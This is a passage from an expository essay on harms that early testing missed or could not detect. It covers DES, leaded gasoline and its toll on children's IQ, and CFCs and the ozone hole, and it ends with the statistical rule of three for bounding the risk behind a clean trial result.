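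The mothers who took the drug may also have been harmed after the trial ended. *Long-term cancer risk in women given diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy* (Titus-Ernstoff, Hatch and colleagues, 2001) reported a 27 percent higher rate of breast cancer in treated mothers, and the rates in the two groups began to diverge within ten years.

### Warnings from animals

Early signs suggested that DES could be harmful. Men working in Dodds's laboratory grew breasts after inhaling the powder. Dodds reported that it could prevent pregnancy or cause abortion in rats and rabbits, and he suggested that it might cause cancer in women. According to *Are the Effects of DES Over?*, experiments from the late 1930s onwards showed that DES could cause tumours in the breasts and genital organs of mice, but the authorities approved it anyway.

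These results should at least have made doctors reluctant to give DES to pregnant women. It is particularly odd that they used a substance known to cause abortion in animals to prevent miscarriage in people, though the effect could have depended on the dose and timing. Still, the early findings did not predict what happened to the daughters. Tumours in mice given a hormone are evidence of a risk to patients who take it, but they give little reason to expect that a baby who looks healthy will fall ill at 19.

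An experiment closer to the human case would have treated pregnant mice and kept their young until they could breed. Later researchers did this and found infertility, malformed reproductive organs and tumours, much as in women. They already knew which harms to look for, so their results may overstate what researchers would have noticed in 1940. But mice mature within a few months, and a simple count of the daughters' litters could have revealed reduced fertility long before the first exposed girl grew up. Berger's mating study of meprobamate in rats stopped at apparently normal newborns, so a study with the same design could not have detected this effect.

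### Harms that remain uncertain

The largest recent study is reassuring about most cancers. *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol* (Boekel, Verloop and colleagues, 2025) followed 12,249 exposed women in the Netherlands through national registries. Overall, they had 98 percent as many cancers as general population rates would predict, with a plausible range of 93 to 104 percent. Their cancer rate was also similar to that of 2,070 unexposed sisters, so it is less likely that a difference in family background hid an effect.

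Vaginal cancer was the exception, at about ten times the expected rate. Among women in their sixties it was still about eight times the expected rate, but there were so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from no increase to a thirtyfold one. Herbst mentions an exposed woman diagnosed with clear cell cancer at 62, and nobody yet knows at what age the risk ends.

The evidence on breast cancer in the daughters is less clear. Hoover and colleagues found it in 3.9 percent of exposed women aged 40 or older and 2.2 percent of unexposed ones, but the unexposed group had only 21 cases, so the true increase could be close to zero. The Dutch study found no meaningful increase and is stronger evidence because of its size. Both results could still be right for the women studied, because doses varied widely between hospitals. Undescended testicles and some other genital abnormalities are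 more common in exposed sons, but the link with testicular cancer is less certain. IARC considered the evidence for that link clear in 1987 and uncertain by 2012, and a later pooled analysis again found a raised risk.

Titus, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*, found little evidence of increased cancer among the granddaughters of women who took DES. They questioned 964 women whose mothers had been exposed before birth and 529 whose mothers had not. The exposed group's overall cancer rate was 17 percent lower, but the data were compatible with anything from about a third of the unexposed group's rate to nearly double it. Four women in the exposed group and one in the unexposed group reported borderline ovarian tumours, which are growths that are not fully cancerous. That difference could easily be due to chance. Two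 women in the exposed group had breast cancer, against six in the smaller unexposed group. Taken at face value, this would mean that a grandmother's DES use protected against breast cancer, but it could also easily be due to chance.

Other possible effects on grandchildren include irregular periods and hypospadias (a misplaced opening of the penis), but studies of hypospadias have had conflicting results. Eighty-four percent of the granddaughters were under 30 when they joined the study, so most had not yet reached the ages at which cancer becomes common.

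## Leaded gasoline and harm too small to see in one person

Lead in car exhaust lowered the IQ of a great many children by a few points each. Examining any one child could not have shown this loss, whereas a doctor examining a DES daughter with cancer could find a tumour.

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of the same fuel, but under a heavy load ordinary gasoline then burns far too fast and the engine knocks. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, gave this account in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), adding that cars used only about 5 percent of the energy in their fuel. In December 1921 his laboratory found that adding 2 to 4 grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline would stop the knock. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005)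 puts the cost at a penny a gallon and shows from company papers that the company's researchers knew alcohol and benzene also worked, although officials later publicly claimed that only lead would. The fuel went on sale in February 1923 under the name Ethyl.

### Why the deaths of 1924 did not settle the matter

In October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Workers at two other plants had died earlier. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. The companies answered that the dead men had worked with the concentrated compound, while drivers bought it diluted more than a thousandfold.

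This distinction was reasonable because concentrated tetraethyl lead gets through the skin and can attack the brain within days, while an engine burns it and emits ordinary lead compounds as fine dust. But doctors had known for at least a century that ordinary lead dust poisons people slowly. Treating the deaths as a manufacturing hazard addressed the fear that Ethyl would drive motorists mad, but left open what years of breathing the dust would do.

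Several scientists asked early on whether leaded gasoline might harm the public. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the Public Health Service, warned his superiors that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The service then asked General Motors whether the fuel might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that the company had considered the matter, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

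The manufacturer suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May. According to the proceedings, Henderson calculated that someone who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead. One authority thought a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson added that many painters and printers already carried about as much lead as their bodies could cope with, so a little more might make them ill. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that adding lead to all of America's gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of it over the country every year.

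Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and an expert on industrial poisons, said that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that seldom produced striking symptoms. Factories could reduce the danger, but she knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even with medical supervision and a conscientious employer. She doubted that anyone could control the danger across a whole country and urged the chemists to find a substitute. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, warned that lead causes vague ill health in far more people than it recognisably poisons. He dismissed any report that "nobody has been sick" as worthless. Later that day the health commissioner of Detroit gave a similar report. His staff had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel. Nine had been ill at some time, none clearly because of Ethyl, and he called the results entirely negative.

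These critics mostly feared slow poisoning in adults and did not predict a small loss of intelligence in children. But they were right that the harm would build up slowly and spread everywhere, and that ordinary doctors would miss it.

They also disagreed with the industry about who had the burden of proof. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist working for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, promised that the company would stop selling the fuel as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard, but said it would not give up something so useful because of opinions. M. Touart, a hospital director, wanted the fuel kept off the market until someone had shown it was not poisonous. Kehoe's rule made early sale almost certain, because it takes years to show that a slow poison is harmful.

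### The study of 252 men

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by 1 January 1926 if possible. Because time was so short, the investigators looked for men who had already been using leaded gasoline. They found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, and examined them there in October and early November 1925.

*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), the U.S. Public Health Service's full account, describes how one physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The other examiners and the laboratories knew only the number, so they could not tell who had used leaded fuel. They measured the lead in each man's stools, tested the strength of his forearms and counted "stippled" red blood cells, whose dark specks can be a sign of lead. The study included a group from lead-dust factories to check that these methods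 could detect lead poisoning.

The table gives the main results that the committee sent to the U.S. Public Health Service (1926).

| Men examined | Number | More than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of stool ash | Stippled blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary gasoline | 36 | 6% | 12% |
| Drivers, leaded gasoline | 77 | 2% | 12% |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | 6% | 24% |
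| Garage workers and fuel handlers, leaded gasoline | 57 | 15% | 46% |
| Workers in lead-dust factories | 61 | over 80% | over 90% |

The committee found no difference between drivers who used leaded fuel and other drivers. Garage workers who handled the fuel seemed to be storing more lead, and the most heavily exposed excreted the most lead. None of them had clear symptoms of lead poisoning after a median exposure of about two years. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that states regulated its distribution and use.

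For 1925 this was a good study of its question. But the results from the factory workers showed only that the methods could detect heavy exposure. All the subjects were grown men, and nobody tested their intelligence. Leaded fuel had never made up more than 5 percent of the gasoline sold in either city, so both groups of drivers breathed similar street air, and the study could not show the effects of living in a city where every car burned leaded fuel. Kovarik writes that, to estimate the public's exposure, the committee relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Independent researchers who measured street air in the 1960s found far more lead than the resulting estimate.

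The committee recognized several of these limits. Its members, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), wrote that they had studied "a relatively small number of individuals" for a "comparatively brief" time. They warned that conditions might become very different if use spread, and that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually result in "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. Edsall, one of the seven members, had told the conference that only long and elaborate studies could measure the hazard.

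### What became of the follow-up

The follow-up took place, but the manufacturer paid for it. *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use* (Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues, 1928) explains that because the committee had found no immediate danger, it seemed right for the industry to bear the cost under the Public Health Service's supervision. The service helped plan the work and saw all the data. Kehoe's laboratory ran the study, and Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director.

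His team examined 35 mechanics who worked only on cars using leaded fuel. Only two years after the committee's report, the fuel had spread so widely that they could no longer find a matching group of mechanics who had certainly never handled such cars. They had to reuse measurements from 1926 for comparison, and admitted that the two years' chemical results were not strictly comparable. Another comparison group, 42 tank-wagon drivers from a place without Ethyl, came for examination but refused to give samples.

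Kovarik writes that independent research returned about 40 years later. In the meantime, the lead and oil industries paid for most of the work on lead and health. They could also restrict what researchers published, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) by Bridbord and Hanson, who helped draft the first federal limits on lead in gasoline.

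### Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead from food and water, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a certain level. He put the threshold for symptoms at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. The public's blood lead levels were well below these thresholds, so he saw no cause for concern.

The first part was partly right. At the 1925 conference, Kehoe reported finding lead in the stools of men from Columbus, Ohio, a city he had chosen because nobody had sold Ethyl there. Howard Haggard of Yale mistakenly blamed leaded gasoline. Edsall suspected a technical error or some exposure that Kehoe had overlooked. Aub said that his laboratory did not find lead in normal people, and that 19 of 26 amputated limbs he had tested had none in the bone. Kehoe's later work treated lead in unexposed people as evidence of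 a natural condition, but paint, pipes, solder and factories had been spreading lead for generations, including in cities without Ethyl.

Kehoe's animals had the same problem. Henderson pointed out at the conference that the control animals, which were supposed to be free of lead, had absorbed it too. Kehoe explained that returned cans of concentrated fluid had overflowed from the storerooms into his laboratory, and that this could not happen with diluted gasoline. That may well have been true, but his comparison was still spoiled. Henderson thought the contamination also showed how lead spreads.

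If the comparison group already carries lead, a study can measure only the effect of additional lead. Suppose everyone in a town smokes at least ten cigarettes a day, and a researcher compares those who smoke ten with those who smoke twelve. He may find no difference in their health and conclude that cigarettes are harmless, even though the town has no non-smokers for comparison.

Mielke writes that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in quantities small enough to understand its effects on health. Kehoe's threshold was also partly circular. He set it by the symptoms a doctor could notice in a single patient, so any harm too slight to notice in one person fell below it by definition, however many people were affected. Bridbord and Hanson recall that even in the early 1970s, doctors associated lead poisoning in children with levels of 60 to 80 micrograms or higher, and there was little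 evidence of harm below that.

### Patterson's natural baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to date the Earth from lead in meteorites, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, water, clothing and even his own hair. He developed strict methods to keep it out, and realised that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead.

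In 1965 Patterson reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but favoured printing it so that others could demolish it. Layers of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment formed since the industrial revolution turned out to contain far more lead than older layers, which confirmed Patterson's main point. He had shown that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were typical but not natural, and that much of the lead came from human activity. He believed this lead was harmful, but he had not measured its effect on anyone's health.

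### Needleman's study of teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, measured the effect in children who seemed well. For *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (Needleman, Gunnoe et al., 1979), he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. Teeth store lead for years, so they record past exposure better than a single blood sample. The researchers gave detailed tests to 58 children from the tenth with the most lead in their teeth and 100 from the tenth with the least. The high-lead children averaged about 102 on an IQ test and the low-lead children about 107. The gap remained after adjusting for other differences, such as the parents' education. Teachers also rated 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and reported more distraction and disorganisation in children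 with more lead in their teeth.

This study was observational, so some unmeasured difference between the families could have explained part of the gap. Critics objected to the choice of children and the statistical adjustments. In 1991 the psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr accused Needleman of misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for companies in a lawsuit over lead pollution. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him in 1992, and a federal review later found errors in the work but no misconduct.

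By then the case no longer rested on his paper alone. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. As blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by about 3.9 points. It fell by another 1.9 points as blood lead rose from 10 to 20. The steepest loss was therefore far below Kehoe's threshold for children, where he had seen nothing to investigate.

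### When lead came out of gasoline

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit on lead in gasoline in December 1973, six years before Needleman's paper, arguing that the law let it act without irrefutable proof of harm. That reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had argued for in 1925. It also helped that new cars happened to need unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to control other pollutants.

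Average blood lead in the United States then fell by more than 90 percent between 1976 and 1995, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022). The share of children aged 1 to 5 with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood dropped from nearly 80 percent in the late 1970s to less than 5 percent in the early 1990s. Two quantities that both fall over 20 years will correlate even if neither affects the other, and the country was also removing lead from paint and plumbing. But the American decline followed the reductions in gasoline lead year by year, and other countries showed the same pattern. An earlier analysis of 17 studies from five continents had found a median correlation of 0.94 between blood lead and gasoline lead.

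Angrand and colleagues added 38 reports and found some exceptions. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in gasoline stayed the same, perhaps because other sources shrank or laboratories improved. In Mumbai, blood lead barely changed while the lead in each litre halved, but people there were also burning about twice as much gasoline. The exceptions suggest that gasoline was not the only source of lead, but they do little to weaken the case that it was a major one.

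Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, extended the record further back by analysing 47 hair samples from people around Salt Lake City, including childhood locks that families had kept. The samples date from 1916 to 2024. Lead averaged about 60 parts per million in the 1960s, 15 in the 1980s and 0.5 after 2020, a roughly hundredfold fall. Two large lead smelters also operated in the valley until around 1970, so the study cannot establish how much of the fall came from gasoline. Each period before 2020 also has fewer than 11 samples. Still, Cerling and colleagues calculate that American gasoline in 1970 contained about 960 grams of lead for every person in the country.

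### A few points across a population

A child who scores 99 on an IQ test instead of 104 because of lead is still in the normal range. The same child could easily score five points higher or lower on another day, and nobody can know what the score would have been without lead. Parents, teachers and doctors therefore had nothing to report, and a system that relied on their reports would have missed the harm.

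The loss is large across a population. IQ tests are designed so that scores average 100 and about 2.3 percent of people fall below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. If lead lowered the scores of 10 million children by five points each, the number below 70 would rise from about 230,000 to about 480,000, and the number above 130 would fall from about 230,000 to about 100,000. But nobody could tell which of the children below 70 would have scored 70 or higher without lead.

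McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points per person. People born in the late 1960s had lost about six points on average. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier childhood blood lead from national use of leaded gasoline. They also assumed that the link between lead and IQ in the pooled studies was causal, that it held for earlier generations and that the loss was permanent. The total includes lead from paint and other sources. It could therefore be far off, but even a tenth of it would be a very large loss from a product whose users had looked healthy after two years.

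## CFCs and harm outside the system that was tested

Thomas Midgley, who ran General Motors' research on leaded gasoline, later developed the first CFC widely sold as a refrigerant. Its testers correctly found that it posed very little danger of fire or poisoning, but the gas damaged the ozone layer.

### A gas that would not burn or poison

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. A leak could poison the household, and some of these refrigerants could also catch fire. In 1928 Charles Kettering of General Motors, which owned Frigidaire, asked Midgley to find something safer.

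Midgley started from the periodic table, according to Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010). Among the elements in known refrigerants, flammability fell from left to right across the table and toxicity fell from bottom to top. Both trends pointed towards fluorine. Many fluorine compounds are poisonous, so this surprised him, but the carbon-fluorine bond seemed unusually stable. He and the chemist Albert Henne made a series of compounds with that bond and tested their boiling points, flammability and toxicity. The best was dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), which went on sale as Freon 12 and is also called CFC-12.

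The first batch of the refrigerant did not harm laboratory animals, partly by luck. According to Salem Press, only one of Midgley's samples of a key ingredient was pure and dry, and he happened to use that one. The others would have produced toxic gases along with the refrigerant.

The US Bureau of Mines then studied the gas at Midgley's suggestion, with advice from Robert Kehoe, who was also defending leaded gasoline. In *RI 3013 Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) write that health and explosion hazards received "primary attention" because the new refrigerant was meant to reduce them. The gas's backers chose it for commercial use while the bureau was still working out what exposure would kill an animal.

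Their haste did not affect the result. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, exposed guinea pigs to various refrigerants for up to two hours. Air containing 0.5 to 1 percent sulphur dioxide killed or seriously injured them within five minutes, while air containing 20 percent CFC-12 caused no injury in two hours. Yant (1932), in *RI 3185 Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane*, called its toxicity "remarkably low". At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled the vapour and blew out a candle with it. Jones and Scott (1946), in *RI 3908 Extinction of Propane & Butane Flames by Dichlorodifluromethane*, noted that the Bureau of Mines later found the gas very good at putting out methane flames.

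Later experiments mostly confirmed the early ones. National Academies Press' *Fluorocarbon 12* describes two volunteers who breathed air containing 1 percent CFC-12 for two and a half hours. Their scores on a test of coordination and mental skill fell by 7 percent. At 11 percent, the gas caused memory loss and an irregular heartbeat within about ten minutes. People have also died from deliberately inhaling fluorocarbons. But an ordinary leak would produce much lower concentrations. If a refrigerator lost 200 grams of CFC-12 into a closed 25-cubic-metre kitchen, the gas would make up about 0.16 percent of the air.

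CFC-12 even passed the kinds of tests that could have exposed thalidomide and DES. IPCS INCHEM, a collection of chemical safety reviews, reports that rats and rabbits breathed air containing 20 percent CFCs, mostly CFC-12, during pregnancy and had no deformed young. Researchers also fed CFC-12 to three generations of rats without affecting their fertility, and a two-year feeding study found no sign of cancer. If Midgley's testers had used pregnant animals and followed the offspring for years, they would only have become more confident that the gas was safe.

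### From the kitchen to the stratosphere

CFC-12 is safe to breathe largely because it hardly reacts with anything. For the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere removes it. Many other pollutants react with gases in the air or wash out in rain within days or weeks, but CFCs last long enough for winds to spread them around the world and carry them into the stratosphere. This layer of air holds about 90 percent of the planet's ozone, mostly between 16 and 50 kilometres up.

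An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms, while ordinary oxygen has two. The British scientist Sydney Chapman explained how ozone forms in 1931, just after CFC-12 had gone into production. Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule, and each loose atom can join another molecule:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. It also helps to protect CFCs near the ground, because the wavelengths that can break them up hardly reach that far down. High in the stratosphere, CFCs lose that protection, and the light knocks off a chlorine atom:

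CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, which makes this a catalytic cycle. One chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a review of the science and policy. Eventually the chlorine returns to the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it.

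This repetition is why tiny amounts matter. In the late 1970s, CFC-12 made up about 230 parts per trillion of the air in the northern hemisphere, according to measurements in IPCS INCHEM. The guinea pigs had breathed nearly a billion times that concentration without injury. This was an enormous margin of safety for animals breathing the gas, but it had no bearing on whether the gas would damage the ozone layer.

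The gas also builds up in the atmosphere. CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 102 years, and CFC-11 (CCl₃F), the other main CFC, has one of about 52 years. If all emissions stopped, the amount of each gas in the air would fall to about 37 percent of its starting level after one lifetime. After a century without emissions, about 38 percent of the CFC-12 and 15 percent of the CFC-11 would remain.

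After the Second World War, manufacturers began using CFCs to propel paint, deodorant and other products out of spray cans. By 1974 the world was producing about 500,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, and about 70 percent went into aerosols. Unlike a refrigerator, which is meant to keep its gas sealed in, a spray can releases all of it in normal use.

### The prediction of 1974

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in every air sample he tested from a ship in the North and South Atlantic. In 1972 the chemical company DuPont responded by inviting the world's CFC producers to form a research panel. In its letter, DuPont estimated that almost a billion pounds of the gases escaped each year and proposed investigating any effects on plants or animals. The question was sensible, but it still concerned toxicity, where CFCs had a very good record.

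Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, asked what eventually happened to CFCs in the atmosphere. They found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would destroy them, so they worked out what would happen in the stratosphere. In 1974 they published the chlorine mechanism, estimating that CFCs might last 40 to 150 years in the air. They calculated that if industry released a million tons a year, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 percent of its ozone. Later that year they warned that if production grew rapidly until 1990, up to half the ozone layer could disappear by 2050.

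Other forecasts varied widely. One group predicted in 1975 that ozone would fall by 2 percent by 1980 and 20 percent by 2000 if CFC production kept growing by about 10 percent a year. Over the years, forecasts of ozone loss based on 1974 emissions ranged from 4 to 18 percent, according to IPCS INCHEM. Forecasts varied in part because they assumed different levels of future production, but also because researchers were still revising the chemistry.

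Before 1987 the aerosol and refrigeration industries argued that the theory lacked evidence and that substitutes would be flammable, toxic and expensive. Kehoe had similarly demanded proof of harm in 1925. The industries were right that nobody had yet observed the predicted ozone loss, but waiting for it was risky because the gases would stay in the air for decades. Scientists could check parts of the theory in the meantime. They measured the build-up of CFCs and found evidence that the gases broke down in the stratosphere, as Molina and Rowland had said. The United States ended most use of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, before anyone had reported a hole in the ozone layer.

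### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply every spring. Scientists measure total ozone in Dobson units, each equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. About 300 units was normal over Antarctica, but in October 1983 the Halley readings fell below 200 for the first time.

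The discovery owed a lot to routine ozone measurements taken at Halley since the 1950s to help with weather forecasting and the study of air circulation. By the early 1980s the survey was considering ending the measurements to save money. Shanklin prepared a graph for an open day in 1983, hoping to reassure the public that ozone had not changed in 20 years. Overall it had not, but the spring values seemed to be falling.

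In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), Farman recalled dismissing slight downward trends in his 1977 data as noise because the two British stations disagreed. That was reasonable, since the instruments were accurate only to within one or two percent. When much lower readings arrived in the early 1980s, he at first suspected faulty equipment. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low ozone from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but few people took notice.

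As defined for the other products, the latency was nearly half a century, from the start of production in December 1930 to the first visible decline in ozone in the late 1970s. The recognition delay was less than ten years, despite these missed chances.

### The reactions missing from the models

Scientists had expected the first effects about 40 kilometres up, where there is so little ozone that they thought the total would hardly change. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that the expected global decline was only about 1 percent per decade. The Antarctic loss was concentrated between about 10 and 20 kilometres, where the models had predicted little depletion.

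Most of the chlorine at that height is normally locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone. As gases, these two hardly react with each other. In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that they react on the surfaces of cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

This turns the chlorine into a form that sunlight can easily split. When the sun returns in spring, it releases chlorine atoms, which begin destroying ozone. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so the second step of the ordinary cycle runs slowly. But two ClO molecules can join, and sunlight then breaks up the pair and releases the chlorine again. The large ozone losses end when the air warms and the clouds disappear.

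Two other explanations were still credible in 1985. Some scientists thought air low in ozone was rising from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. In 1987 NASA flew instruments through the hole and found large amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was low, which was strong evidence for the chlorine theory.

Molina and Rowland used theory to identify the danger of CFCs 11 years before anyone published evidence of the ozone hole. But their theory missed the largest effect because nobody had included the reactions on polar clouds. Many models predicted that ozone loss would be fairly even around the world, while the actual loss over the South Polar region reached 15 to 40 percent each spring. The forecasts were good enough to justify cutting emissions, but they did not show where or how fast the harm would appear.

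The mistaken forecasts also influenced the search for evidence. Ozone researchers were watching for a small change high in the atmosphere, so few were following reports from Antarctica. NASA's satellite instruments deteriorated within a year of their 1978 launch, and an expert panel judged them unsuitable for monitoring the small changes the models predicted. But the change over Antarctica was large enough for even these instruments to detect.

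### What NASA did with the low readings

In a popular story, NASA's software threw away the satellite's low readings, and its scientists found them only after Farman's paper. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits he often told it this way before checking the details.

The software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles, which describe how ozone typically varies with height. The lowest profile contained 200 Dobson units in total. The software could not reliably calculate amounts far below that, and such a low reading could come from a real loss of ozone or a faulty instrument. It therefore flagged any value below 180 units and kept it out of the normal results, but did not delete it.

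Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, write that processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not handle the October 1983 data until June 1984 (Gavin says August). They say the team found the problem within hours. The team suspected a fault because the satellite was well past its intended one-year life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared its readings with those from a trusted station at the South Pole, which were normal and about twice as high as the satellite's. But the station's figures were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Halley's figures could have exposed the error, but the British had not sent them to the international archive.

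In October 1984 new South Pole data agreed with the satellite. The team extended the standard profiles to lower ozone levels so that the software could process the flagged readings, and in December they submitted a summary for a conference the following August. Farman's paper appeared between the submission and the conference. The satellite maps then showed that the loss covered all of Antarctica, which measurements from a single station could not have shown.

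In October 1983 Shanklin had already written to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values at Halley. Someone there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. Even if it had, the team could not have answered immediately, because that month's data had not yet been processed.

Bhartia and McPeters have an obvious interest in defending their own team. Farman, who was much less charitable, said in an interview quoted in a reader's comment below Gavin's article that the software was flagging about 70 percent of the October data and nobody was looking. But even he thought that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985, several months before his paper came out. His account and the December summary are good evidence against the popular story, although they don't confirm that the team noticed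 within hours. The flag itself seems to have been a sensible precaution. Most of the delay came from slow processing, a bad reading on the ground and scientists who did not know about each other's data.

### The treaty and the long recovery

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Bhartia and McPeters note that planning for controls began before the ozone hole was discovered, and say the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing. It did help to win public support afterwards. Governments repeatedly tightened the treaty, and by 2010 they had phased out CFC production worldwide, apart from small exemptions.

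*Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* estimates that up to two-thirds of the ozone layer could have disappeared by 2065 without action. That figure depends on how fast CFC use would have grown, but even a much smaller loss would have been serious. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were among the replacements, contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone as CFCs do, but like CFCs they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 countries agreed to reduce HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that had already restricted CFCs.

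The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries kept their commitments. CFCs were already building up in 1980, so this would not be a complete return to the atmosphere of 1930. In 2066, the air will still contain about a third of the CFC-11 and well over half of the CFC-12 that it contained in 2010, the year of the worldwide phase-out, plus more that has leaked since then from old refrigerators and insulating foam.

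## How much harm a clean result can rule out

A clean test result is still evidence against frequent harms. If 300 patients take a new drug and none has a stroke, the drug is almost certainly not causing strokes in one patient in ten, but it could easily be causing them in one in 10,000. The smallest risk that the test would probably have revealed, called the detection limit, lies between these two rates.

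### The rule of three

Suppose each patient runs a risk p of being harmed. One patient escapes with probability 1 − p, and n patients all escape with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that what happens to one does not affect the others. The largest risk that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no harm is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of n patients is harmed, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3 in n.

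Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons reporting operations without any deaths or complications. They credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. The rule works well even for small groups. For 20 patients it gives 15 percent, and the exact answer is 14 percent. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported damage to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Across the series, the upper bound for such injuries ranged from 0.4 to 12 percent of operations. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend such an operation as the method of choice based on one series.

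Jung's thalidomide series had 300 patients, which gives a bound of 3/300, or 1 percent. But he reported normal blood in only 20 patients, so his bound for blood disorders was 14 percent. For harm to embryos, n is the number of his patients who were in early pregnancy. If none were, n was zero, and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever p is. The series would have looked just as clean if thalidomide had harmed every embryo it reached, and adding another 300,000 patients who were not pregnant would have made no difference.

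The 95 percent means that if the true risk were 1 percent, only about one in twenty series of 300 patients would show no harm. The chance that a drug with a clean series has a true risk below 1 percent also depends on how dangerous the drug seemed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

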